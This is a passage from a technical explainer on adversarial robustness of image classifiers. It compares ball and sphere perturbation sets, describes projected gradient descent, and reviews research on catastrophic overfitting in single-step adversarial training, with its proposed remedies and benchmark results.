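Suppose such a network misclassifies a point p inside the ball, and p is not the origin. Moving p directly away from the origin keeps the label wrong and eventually takes the point across the sphere, so sphere-robustness again implies ball-robustness unless the ball contains the origin. Every score is zero at the origin, and this tie counts as an error. If the network is correct everywhere else, the origin is an enclosed error region consisting of one point.

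The rays here start at the origin, not x, so the correct region need not be star-shaped around x. Let the score be 2|x₁| − x₂, which four ReLU units without biases can compute, and suppose the classifier errs when it is zero or less. The errors fill a wedge that opens upwards from the origin. From x = (1, 0), perturbations in the direction (−1, 1) enter the wedge at a size of about 0.94 and leave it at about 2.83, after which the label is correct again. But the wedge continues upwards, so every larger sphere around x crosses it. On the sphere of radius 3, for example, the perturbation (−1, 2.83) causes an error.

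*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) proves a closely related theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, no biases and a single score. The theorem is about where in the ball the score is lowest, which matters even if the score never falls far enough to cause an error. If ‖x‖ ≥ ε, or if there are fewer hidden units than input dimensions, some perturbation that minimizes the score lies on the sphere. Otherwise, one lies either on the sphere or at δ = −x, which moves the input to the origin.

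With fewer hidden units than inputs, there is a direction in which moving the input doesn't change the score, so any perturbation can be extended in that direction to the sphere. If ‖x‖ ≥ ε, the origin is not strictly inside the ball, so scaling a perturbed input up or down brings it to the sphere. Scaling up lowers a negative score, scaling down lowers a positive one, and neither changes a score of zero, so the input can always reach the sphere without its score rising. This scaling argument works for any number of layers.

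Under L∞, an image satisfies ‖x‖ ≥ ε if its brightest pixel is at least ε, which is true of almost any photograph at ε = 8/255. Awasthi and colleagues therefore expect adversarial perturbations on real data to always have size ε. That inference depends on the network having no biases. The three-unit network h has one hidden layer with biases. At x = 4 and ε = 3, the input is larger than ε, but changes of −3 and +3 leave h at zero, while a change of −2 raises it to 1. The worst perturbation is strictly inside the ball because the biases allow h to have a bump away from the origin.

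Most image networks have constants of this kind. The convolutions in Swaminathan and Akgün's CIFAR-100 network have no biases, but each is followed by batch normalisation, which normally adds a learned constant. Subtracting an average image from the input of an otherwise bias-free network only moves the point of the cones from the all-zero input to the average image.

### Looking for enclosed regions

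These guarantees don't cover the usual image networks, so whether those networks have enclosed error regions has to be tested empirically. Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, computed the exact decision boundaries of small ReLU networks with random weights and biases. Of the networks with two inputs and one hidden layer, 8.1% had at least one bounded piece of boundary, which encloses a region. For networks with 15 hidden units, the average number of bounded pieces was 0.16 with two inputs, 0.04 with three and 0.02 with four. Each average comes from 50 networks, so the last one may reflect a single network. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes the method impractical for images. Training could also create enclosed regions that random weights rarely produce.

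Swaminathan and Akgün took four images that a trained image classifier gave the same label and joined them into a loop of images that all kept this label. They then tried to fill the loop with a surface, made of small patches, on which the label also stayed the same. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops, across six ImageNet classifiers, at a resolution of half a grey level per pixel. They conclude that the results are consistent with "simply connected" decision regions, in which every loop can shrink to a point without leaving the region.

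In a plane, a simply connected region can't surround a region of errors, because a loop around the errors couldn't shrink to a point without crossing them. In three or more dimensions it can, because a loop in image space can slip past an enclosed error region, just as a loop of string around a ball can slip over the top. A method that fills loops would therefore not detect an enclosed error region, even a large one. To show that their method could fail, Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region with a hole in two of its 3,072 dimensions. The hole extends without end through the other 3,070, so it is a tunnel rather than an enclosed region. Their method correctly failed to fill a loop around the tunnel, provided the tunnel wasn't narrower than the resolution.

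## Projected gradient descent: an attack that searches the ball and usually ends on the sphere

A wide network can have errors inside the ball that don't reach the sphere, so an attack on such a network should be free to search the whole ball. The standard attack that does this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that raise the loss and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. It became standard as part of a method for training networks to resist attacks.

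### Training as a minimum over maxima

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of such training as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, L is the loss, and E is the average over images x with correct labels y. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the δ in S that gives the highest loss for the current weights. The trainer then chooses weights that make the average of these highest losses as low as possible, which is the outer minimum. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the trainer runs an attack, adds the perturbations it finds, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

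The formula works with any S. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to reflect which images look alike to a person. They used the L∞ ball but called for better measures of similarity. A low enough value of the formula guarantees correct labels for perturbations of every size up to ε if S is a ball, but only for perturbations of size exactly ε if S is a sphere.

The guarantee depends on finding the true inner maximum, which is too hard to compute exactly for large networks, so PGD approximates it. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way was 56.1% accurate under the one-step attack FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

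### One step of the attack

PGD works as follows.

1. Choose a random starting δ in the ball. (Some versions start at zero.)
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ and move δ in a direction that raises the loss. Under L∞, every entry moves by a fixed step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under L2, δ moves a distance α along the gradient.
3. If δ is now outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point of the ball. Then clip the pixels of x + δ to the valid range.
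4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

The third step is the projection. For the L∞ ball, it clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For the L2 ball, *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) gives two cases. If δ is longer than ε, the attack shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. Otherwise it leaves δ unchanged. An attack restricted to the sphere would rescale δ to length ε in both cases.

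Suppose there are two pixels, ε = 0.5 under L2, and α = 0.2. The gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the step adds 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16). The table shows this step from two values of δ.

| δ before the step | δ after the step | Length | Projected onto the ball | Rescaled to the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.02) | (0.24, 0.18) | 0.3 | (0.24, 0.18) | (0.4, 0.3) |
| (0.36, 0.20) | (0.48, 0.36) | 0.6 | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.3) |

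In the first row, PGD stays inside the ball and computes its next gradient there, while the sphere version projects the point onto the surface and never tests points in the interior.

This difference matters when the loss peaks inside the ball, as it does for the three-unit network h. This network is flat except between t = 1 and t = 3, peaks at t = 2, and causes errors between t = 1.5 and t = 2.5. Suppose x = 0, ε = 3, and PGD climbs h in steps of 0.75. A run that starts at 1.1 moves to 1.85, overshoots the peak to 2.6, and then alternates between those two points without reaching the sphere. There is an error at 1.85 but not at 2.6, so a run of 20 steps lands on an error ten times but ends on a correctly classified point. An attack should therefore record every error it finds, not just test its last point. *Square Attack*, which tries random changes instead of following gradients, stops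 at the first error. An attack that rescaled to −3 or +3 after each step would find no errors. PGD can also fail here, because h is flat on two-thirds of the ball and a run that starts there never moves.

### Reasons for preferring the ball

The usual argument for the ball is that anyone who can make a large change can also make a smaller one. This is sound for someone who edits an image file. Carlini and colleagues make a related argument that is also sound. They limit the size of a change so that the image's correct label stays the same, and if a change of size ε is small enough for this, so is any smaller change.

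Neither argument applies when the process that produces the perturbation also fixes its size. Random noise comes close to this case. If each of d entries receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the noise has a Euclidean length close to σ√d when d is large, so it almost always lies near a single sphere. A fixed size is also the better description when an experimenter adds a vector of set length inside a language model, or wants to know how the share of harmful directions changes with the radius.

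A network that is robust throughout a ball is also robust at all smaller radii, but if it fails at radius ε, its robustness radius could be anywhere from 0 to ε. A result at one radius also doesn't show which of two networks is more robust at smaller radii. Goodwin and colleagues trained networks to resist L2 perturbations, some with one step of PGD and some with seven, then attacked them at a range of radii. The one-step networks were more accurate at small radii, and the seven-step networks were more accurate at large ones.

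Convenience is a third reason to use the ball, but a weaker one than the other two. The ball is convex, so every point outside it has exactly one nearest point in it, and the average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) links the popularity of the L∞ ball to the simple formula for its projection. But the same paper adapts PGD to limits on the number of changed pixels, which define non-convex sets, since averaging two perturbations that each change one pixel can give one that changes two. Under L2, rescaling to the sphere is even simpler than projecting onto the ball. For norms other than L2 and L∞, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) describe projection onto the ball as non-trivial in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*.

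The ball is still the standard choice in 2026. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) counts an image as robustly classified only if the network is correct on the whole ball around it, and calls the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 the most common case for CIFAR. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses PGD on small pictures of clothing. The attack starts at a random point in the L∞ ball, takes 20 steps of 0.25ε, and projects back onto the ball after each step.

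### A theorem about wide random networks

PGD may stop anywhere in the ball, but it tends to end on the sphere. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that it does so for a network with a single hidden layer of m units and random weights, as it would have before training. The activation function is the softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. The loss is the squared difference between the network's output f and the correct value y, and PGD starts at a random point inside an L2 ball.

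The theorem requires m to be at least of order d^(5/2), where d is the number of input entries, and both ε and the step size α to be small enough. Then, with high probability, PGD reaches a point on the sphere whose distance from a local maximum of the loss is at most proportional to √α, in a number of steps at most proportional to 1/α². If α then shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, PGD converges to the maximum itself.

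The proof has three main steps.

1. The gradient of the loss is 2(f − y) times the gradient of f. Deng and colleagues assume that f stays at least a fixed distance from y throughout the ball. They prove that, with high probability, the gradient of f also stays longer than some fixed length. The gradient of the loss is therefore not zero anywhere in the ball.
2. Every step that ends inside the ball then raises the loss by at least a fixed multiple of α. The loss has an upper limit in the ball, so PGD can't keep taking such steps forever and must reach the sphere.
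3. On the sphere, PGD slides along the surface as long as part of the gradient points along it. Deng and colleagues show that a run from a random start avoids the places where the loss is lowest and that it can't get stuck at a saddle point, so it settles near a local maximum.

A smooth loss has zero gradient at any maximum inside the ball. If a network's loss gradient is never zero there, its highest loss must be on the sphere. When an error means a loss above some threshold, such a network is robust throughout the ball of radius ε if it is robust on the sphere of radius ε.

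Much of this happens because ε is small. In a small enough ball, the gradients of f at any two points have nearly the same direction, so the network behaves almost like a linear one. Deng and colleagues also show that below a further threshold for ε, the loss has only one local maximum on the sphere, so PGD finds the worst perturbation.

The theorem's setting differs greatly from the networks people attack in practice, starting with its single hidden layer. For CIFAR-10, d^(5/2) is about 520 million hidden units. The limit on ε is of order 1/(log m)², or about 0.0025 if the unspecified constant is 1, while the usual L2 radius is 0.5.

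Training causes a deeper problem because, as a network learns to output y, f − y approaches zero and so does the gradient of the loss. The assumption behind the first step of the proof then fails. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of training a convolutional network on MNIST by starting PGD from points where the loss was lowest. PGD escaped from these points easily after a few rounds of adversarial training on inputs scaled to small values, but escaping was significantly harder after many rounds.

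### Where PGD ends on trained networks

Under L∞, a perturbation is on the sphere if even one entry is at the limit. A random start with 3,072 entries already has at least one very close to the limit, and the projection moves any entry that exceeds the limit back to it. We should therefore expect PGD to end on the L∞ sphere. The number of entries at the limit is more informative, because it measures how close δ is to a corner of the cube.

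Moon and colleagues ran PGD until it converged on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε equal to eight grey levels. The perturbations ended mostly at corners of the ball, and the results on ImageNet were similar. Moon and colleagues give the same explanation as for FGSM, that each step aims at the best perturbation for a linear approximation of the loss.

Mądry and colleagues' measurements fit less well with the idea that PGD ends at corners of the L∞ ball. They restarted PGD many times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the local maxima it found. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Two corners at right angles would be about 1.7 times as far apart. If these figures are typical, many pixel changes were smaller than the limit, though the perturbations could still have been on the sphere.

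The number and size of the steps affect whether the attack can reach the boundary. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8 and 7 steps of two grey levels, so a pixel could move at most 14 levels. From a random start between −8 and 8, a pixel may need to move up to 16 levels to reach the far limit, so about one in eight would fall short even if no gradient ever changed sign. With Durgule's settings, a pixel can move 5ε in total, which is more than enough. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) treats being able to reach the boundary as crucial when choosing step sizes. One of its choices for T steps is ε/√T. Under L2, these steps would just reach the sphere from the centre even if each were at right angles to all the others.

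PGD might also tend to end on the sphere whatever the network, because projection puts any step that leaves the ball back on its surface. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) makes this point and proposes an alternative that never leaves the ball. At each step, the Frank-Wolfe attack finds the best perturbation in the ball for a linear approximation of the loss, then moves part of the way towards it.

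Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20 steps of this attack on ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. On both, the perturbations had nearly the maximum L∞ norm. This is not very surprising, because under L∞ the final perturbation is a weighted average of corners of the ball, one for each step. If even one pixel's gradient keeps the same sign at every step, the change to that pixel is exactly ε or −ε, which puts the perturbation on the sphere.

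Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also measured the L2 length of the Frank-Wolfe attack's perturbation as a share of ε√d, the length at a corner. For example, averaging the corners (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε) gives (ε, 0), which is on the surface but has a share of only 0.71. The share was close to 1 on adversarially trained networks and lower on ordinary ones. They proved that the share can be exactly 1 only if every gradient sign stays the same along the attack's path, in which case the attack ends where FGSM would. They did not use PGD because a large enough step size drives its share to 1 on any network. Reaching a corner is therefore weaker evidence about the loss when the attack is PGD than when it is Frank-Wolfe.

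Square Attack provides indirect evidence that attackers lose little by staying on the boundary of the ball. Apart from clipping, every perturbation it tries is on that boundary, and it has still sometimes beaten attacks that use gradients.

Olivier and Raj rely on this pattern when they replace the ball with the sphere, arguing that little is lost because strong attacks like PGD nearly always return perturbations of the maximum allowed size. But PGD's endpoint is a poor guide to where the errors are. PGD searches for the highest loss and, unless it is set to stop when the label changes, continues to increase the loss afterward. If an image's nearest error is at distance 1/255, PGD with ε = 8/255 may still return a perturbation of size 8/255. On some trained models, PGD also stops well short of the sphere.

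### Why success should not fall as the radius grows

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the network's accuracy against the radius to check whether an attack succeeds less often at a larger radius. A perfect attack on the ball always passes this check, because the balls are nested. Its success rate can stay level between two radii if no test image has a robustness radius between them, so their requirement that the rate strictly increase is slightly too demanding.

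Real attacks can fail the check. If α is a fixed share of ε, as in Durgule's settings, a larger radius means longer steps, and PGD may jump over a narrow error region that it would have found at a smaller radius. More steps, shorter steps or more random starts can help. The attacker can also carry over every error found at a smaller radius, since the larger ball still contains it. This makes the curve move in the right direction but hides the evidence that PGD missed errors, so it is best to look at the raw results first. Comparing results image by image also helps. If PGD fails on an image it fooled the model on at a smaller radius but succeeds on a new one, the overall success rate stays the same even though PGD missed a known error.

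A perfect attack on the sphere can fail this check. For the network h at x = 0, it finds the error at +2 when the radius is 2 but nothing when the radius is 3, even though it tries every allowed perturbation. On spheres, then, a fall in success could mean either a poor search or a real gap in the perturbation sizes that cause errors. The ball also has a practical advantage, because it lets researchers tell a bad attack from a good one without knowing the true robust accuracy.

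A weak attack can still pass, for instance by missing the same share of errors at every radius. Carlini and colleagues therefore also check that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing at very large radii. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) report an attack that fails this check. They adversarially trained an MNIST network at an L∞ radius of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every digit solid grey. Under the same PGD attack they had used in training, the network still had an accuracy of 80%. With a smaller step size and 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 30%. When they used the gradient itself instead of its signs and ran 2,000 steps, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

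## Training on full-size steps: robust at the maximum, broken below it

PGD makes adversarial training slow because it needs a new gradient for every step of the attack on every batch. Single-step adversarial training replaces PGD with FGSM, which needs only one gradient. Training then uses one perturbation per image, which moves every pixel by the full ε. The resulting network can classify images correctly after the full FGSM step but misclassify them after shorter steps in the same direction.

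### A sudden collapse

In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter made single-step adversarial training work. Researchers had long thought it useless because the resulting networks had almost no accuracy under PGD. Their variant, fast adversarial training, uses a single step of PGD from a random start in the L∞ ball. With their recommended step size of 1.25ε, about five in eight pixels change by the full ε, so practically every training perturbation lies on the sphere.

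The method nearly matched the robustness of PGD training, but it sometimes failed abruptly. Partway through a run, accuracy under PGD would fall to about zero while accuracy under the single-step attack rose towards 100%. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. The network overfits to the single-step attack, not to the training images, and the same pattern appears on test images.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, followed one such failure batch by batch. They ran fast adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. After 240 batches of the 71st epoch, accuracy began to fall rapidly under seven-step PGD and rose under FGSM. At the end of training, the networks' test accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM, 0.1% under 50-step PGD with ten random starts, and 0.0% under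 AutoAttack. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's suite of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the nearest error, and Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, gave the same result. Robustness collapsed after the 49th epoch, and the final accuracy was 49.0% under FGSM and 0.0% under 50-step PGD. The problem also occurs with larger photographs. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* lists an ImageNet network trained with plain FGSM at 6/255 that had 48.55% accuracy on unperturbed images and 0.08% under PGD.

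On both of Kim and colleagues' datasets, the collapsed networks were more accurate under FGSM than on unperturbed images. Their accuracy on unperturbed images was 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 26.2% on Tiny ImageNet. When the researchers applied FGSM only to the CIFAR-10 images that the network already classified correctly, accuracy fell by just 0.1 points, to 84.4%. The step therefore caused almost no errors, and it corrected the network's prediction for about one test image in ten.

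### Errors partway along the step

To find out what happens between the original image and the full step, Kim and colleagues defined a measure called distortion. Let δ be the full FGSM step, and let S be the set of images that the network classifies correctly both at x and at x + δ. Distortion is the share of S for which some shorter step causes an error:

d = |{ x in S : the network mislabels x + kδ for some k between 0 and 1 }| / |S|.

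If the network classifies eight images out of ten correctly at both ends, but mislabels two of those eight at k = 0.3, then d is 25%. A linear classifier always has a distortion of zero, because its correct region is convex. Kim and colleagues tested 100 values of k for each image. This test would miss an error region that fits between two of these values, but the gap is less than a tenth of a grey level.

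During fast adversarial training, distortion first appeared in the 22nd epoch, when accuracy under PGD collapsed. It disappeared around the 45th epoch, and the network recovered its robustness. Distortion returned after about the 72nd epoch, and the network never recovered. Distortion never appeared in training with two-step PGD or with TRADES, another method that uses several attack steps. The timing is good evidence that distortion and collapse are connected, but it doesn't show which causes the other.

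After the collapse, seven-step PGD also made smaller pixel changes on average, and the squared length of the loss gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value. PGD had been pushing most pixels towards their limits, but now it caused errors with many pixels still well short of those limits. This fits a loss surface that curves sharply near the image, where the direction that raises the loss changes from one step to the next.

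### Training on the shortest step that fools the network

Kim and colleagues concluded that the main cause of distortion was the fixed length of the training step. Their remedy chooses a length for each image:

1. Compute a single-step perturbation δ, as in fast adversarial training.
2. Divide it into c equal parts and run the network on x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c and so on up to x + δ.
3. Train on the shortest of these steps that gives a wrong label. If the network already mislabels x, train on x itself. If every label is right, train on x + δ.

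With c = 4, if the network misclassifies the points at half and three quarters of the step, it trains on the closer one, x + δ/2. The extra checks take little compute because they need no gradients.

Early in training the network mislabels most images, so it mainly trains on unperturbed ones, and the average perturbation grows as the network improves. Kim and colleagues tested whether this gradual growth was enough to prevent a collapse by running fast adversarial training with ε set in each epoch to the average size their remedy had used. The network still collapsed, so the benefit came from choosing a length for each image.

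The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, each an average of three runs.

| Training method | Unperturbed | FGSM | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Remedy with c = 3 | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| Two-step PGD training | 86.6% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| Seven-step PGD training | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

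The remedy prevented the collapse and kept distortion at zero. It took about a third as long as seven-step PGD training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was seven points lower. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached 7.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 10.3% for two-step PGD training. On the CIFAR-10 training images, it reached nearly 100% under seven-step PGD, so much of its shortfall on test images is ordinary overfitting.

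### One ray is not a sphere

These networks are a practical case of robustness at ε without robustness below it, but only along one ray, the FGSM direction. FGSM tests only one point on the sphere, so passing it does not show that a network is sphere-robust.

The collapsed networks are almost certainly not robust everywhere on the sphere. Suppose that ε = 8/255 and a fifth of the FGSM step causes an error, so each pixel has moved by 1.6 grey levels. If one of those pixels moves by the full eight levels instead, the perturbation has an L∞ norm of exactly ε and lies on the sphere. A few extra grey levels in one pixel will rarely restore the correct label. The errors that PGD finds are probably on the sphere too, since a perturbation needs only one pixel at the limit to lie there.

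The experiments establish that a perturbation can cause an error even when a longer one in the same direction does not. The correctly classified region around such an image is therefore not star-shaped. The errors need not form an enclosed region, since they may belong to a larger one that reaches the sphere in another direction. There also need not be a gap in the perturbation sizes that cause errors, because a full-size perturbation can be harmless in one direction and cause an error in another.

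### Is the fixed size to blame?

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, also named the fixed step as the probable main cause. They measured how far the loss at the end of an FGSM step differed from its linear approximation at x. This error jumped as the network collapsed in plain FGSM training, but stayed negligible in TRADES training. Their remedy keeps the single fixed-size step and adds a penalty for nonlinearity. A network trained this way reached 49.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD. A fixed step can therefore be safe if the loss stays close enough to linear for the step to point in a harmful direction.

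Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) ran the most direct tests in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255, and it collapsed in the 13th epoch. A new decision boundary then crossed the FGSM direction. Accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose again with longer steps, much as Kim and colleagues had described.

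They then resumed training from the 12th epoch and tested the network after each batch. Between batches 140 and 392, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell to zero, while FGSM steps of 20%, 60% and 100% all became about equally harmless. The 20% step began to cause more errors than the full one only after batch 392. In this run, the network lost its robustness before the new boundary appeared, so the boundary looks more like a consequence of the collapse than its cause. Kim and colleagues saw distortion rise during the collapse itself, but they used a random start and tested many more step lengths, so the order may depend on the method or on how many step lengths are tested.

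Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained networks with a one-step version of DeepFool. It uses the linear formula to estimate the distance to the boundary and moves each image just beyond that point, so its step has no fixed size. Training with it at 8/255 also collapsed, but more slowly. Accuracy under PGD began to fall around the 36th epoch and reached zero around the 65th. The attack lost its effect because its steps had become too short. No new boundary appeared along the attack direction, and longer steps still did more harm than shorter ones.

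A fixed size is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with fixed FGSM steps of various lengths and tested every network at 8/255. The final network had 36.4% accuracy under 50-step PGD when trained with a step of 5/255, but only 0.1% with a step of 6/255. The direction of the perturbation also affects whether training collapses. When they took perturbations from random-start FGSM and stretched them to the same L2 length as plain FGSM's, training stayed stable as long as the original gradient step was at most 0.75ε. In these runs, the random start had more influence on the direction.

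Another variant started each perturbation at a random corner of the cube and then took a gradient step. Nearly all the resulting perturbations lay on the L∞ sphere, yet the networks did not collapse at step sizes below 1.5ε. At its best, this variant was as robust as one with random starts throughout the ball (42.7% under 50-step PGD for both). Training only on the sphere can therefore work if the perturbations cover enough of it.

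*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* offers a further comparison. Single-step L2 training also uses full-size steps, but at a radius of 32/255 it remained stable, whereas L∞ training at 8/255 collapsed. The paper attributes the difference to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. It measures concentration with a participation ratio,

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²,

where g is the gradient. PR₁ is 1 if only one of the d entries is non-zero, and d if all have the same magnitude. The cosine of the angle between the L2 step and the FGSM step is √(PR₁/d). For g = (3, 4), PR₁ is 49/25 = 1.96 and the cosine is about 0.99, so the two steps nearly coincide. For g = (1, 0) the cosine is 0.71. When the gradient is concentrated, FGSM moves thousands of pixels by the full ε even though they hardly affect the loss. The ratio dropped sharply as the networks collapsed.

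The two attacks differ in strength, which weakens the comparison between norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L∞ step of 8/255 in every pixel has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, some 14 times the L2 radius of 32/255. The paper also reports results for norms between L2 and L∞, and those closer to L2 prevented collapse. But these norms also allow less total change at a given ε, so either the perturbation's shape or its shorter length could explain the result.

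### A trigger in the perturbation

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) offers another explanation, comparing the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that someone trains into a network so that a particular pattern, the trigger, determines the label it predicts. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so its perturbations can contain patterns specific to each class. According to this account, the network learns to predict the label from these patterns, partly through a separate pathway, and relies less on the image.

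This would explain why the FGSM step corrected about a tenth of the labels in Kim and colleagues' test. It may also explain why shorter steps cause errors, since the pattern might be too faint for the network to detect at a fifth of its full strength.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea at ε = 16/255, twice the usual radius. They kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a training term that pushed new directions away from that average. The term raised the final accuracy of fast adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 34.0% under ten-step PGD. They also found that collapsed networks had some unusually large weights, and that penalizing these weights prevented the collapse in all three runs. One epoch of training on unperturbed images could reverse the collapse, but it tended to return.

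The evidence for triggers is mixed. Many penalties unrelated to triggers also stabilise single-step training, so the success of the added term is only weak support. FGSM's perturbations within a class were also less alike than PGD's, although a consistent mark on each class should have made them closely alike. Zhao and colleagues point instead to the network's predictions, which were more uniform within each class on FGSM examples than on PGD examples. They blame the narrow range of directions that a single step can take, and give fixed size no special role.

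### Drift that the training loss does not register

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked for the cause in the network's weights. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

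Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their current ones and recomputed the attack at each point. On the lines that ended in collapsed weights, the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. Training adjusts the weights only in response to changes in its loss, so nothing moved them back.

More frequent checkpoints showed that the cosine between the attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. This agrees with Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's finding that FGSM steps of every length became harmless before short ones became harmful. Both results suggest that the single step initially fails more because of its direction than its length. Smaller steps alone didn't reveal the problem either, since the collapsed network appeared to be 86% accurate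 under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255.

Pan's measurements explain why a collapsed network stays collapsed, but they explain less well why it collapses in the first place. Pan's theory relies on the assumption that the weights drift at random, with no consistent direction. Pan acknowledges that plain FGSM training breaks this assumption, so something in that training pushes the weights away from robustness. The fixed step could still be part of the cause. The loss stays flat because training measures it at only one perturbation per image, and it would have risen if training had also measured it at the perturbations where PGD finds errors.

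Pan's practical remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value, and leaves the step size unchanged. Pan combined this with a training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on unperturbed and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none did with them, though Pan notes that four successful runs are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The resets did not fix plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually lose their robustness too.

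### Where fast methods stand in 2026

Results are hard to compare across papers because networks and training schedules differ. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) therefore trained models with more than twenty methods under one protocol, with three runs per method and ε = 8/255. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. NuAT penalises differences between outputs on clean and perturbed images, and LIET removes label information during training.

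| Training method | Unperturbed | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% | 49 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 116 |
| Fast adversarial training | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 |
| Kim and colleagues' remedy | 84.8% | 51.5% | 38.3% | 35 |
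| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 |

The best single-step methods now come within half a point of PGD training in less than half the time. The row with weight averaging is the fair comparison, because the fast methods use averaging too. For every method, Pan and Yao keep the version of the network that did best under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so plain FGSM could score 37.3% and still collapse later in training.

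Kim and colleagues' remedy is now well behind other methods in robust accuracy. In the benchmark, it has one of the highest accuracies on unperturbed images, but its accuracy is 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a gap of about four points for PGD training with weight averaging. One likely reason for the low AutoAttack score is that the remedy trains on the shortest step that causes an error, which is often a weaker example than the point of highest loss. The benchmark's training settings may partly explain the large gap between PGD and AutoAttack, since the two scores were less than two points apart in Kim and colleagues' own tests and in Li and Yu's.

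With the resets, Pan reports 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, level with PGD training. The same method reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.90% for PGD training, and 20.47% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 19.77%. The resets never triggered on those two datasets, so the gains came from the penalties on the network's outputs. These penalties need careful tuning. At the strength that worked best on CIFAR-10, one of them reduced accuracy under AutoAttack to 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny ImageNet.

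## Minimum-norm attacks: finding the robustness radius by changing the sphere's size

FGSM and PGD need a radius before they start, and their result concerns that radius alone: either they find an error within ε or they don't. A minimum-norm attack has no preset radius. It looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, which means solving

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the classifier mislabels x + δ and every pixel of x + δ is valid.

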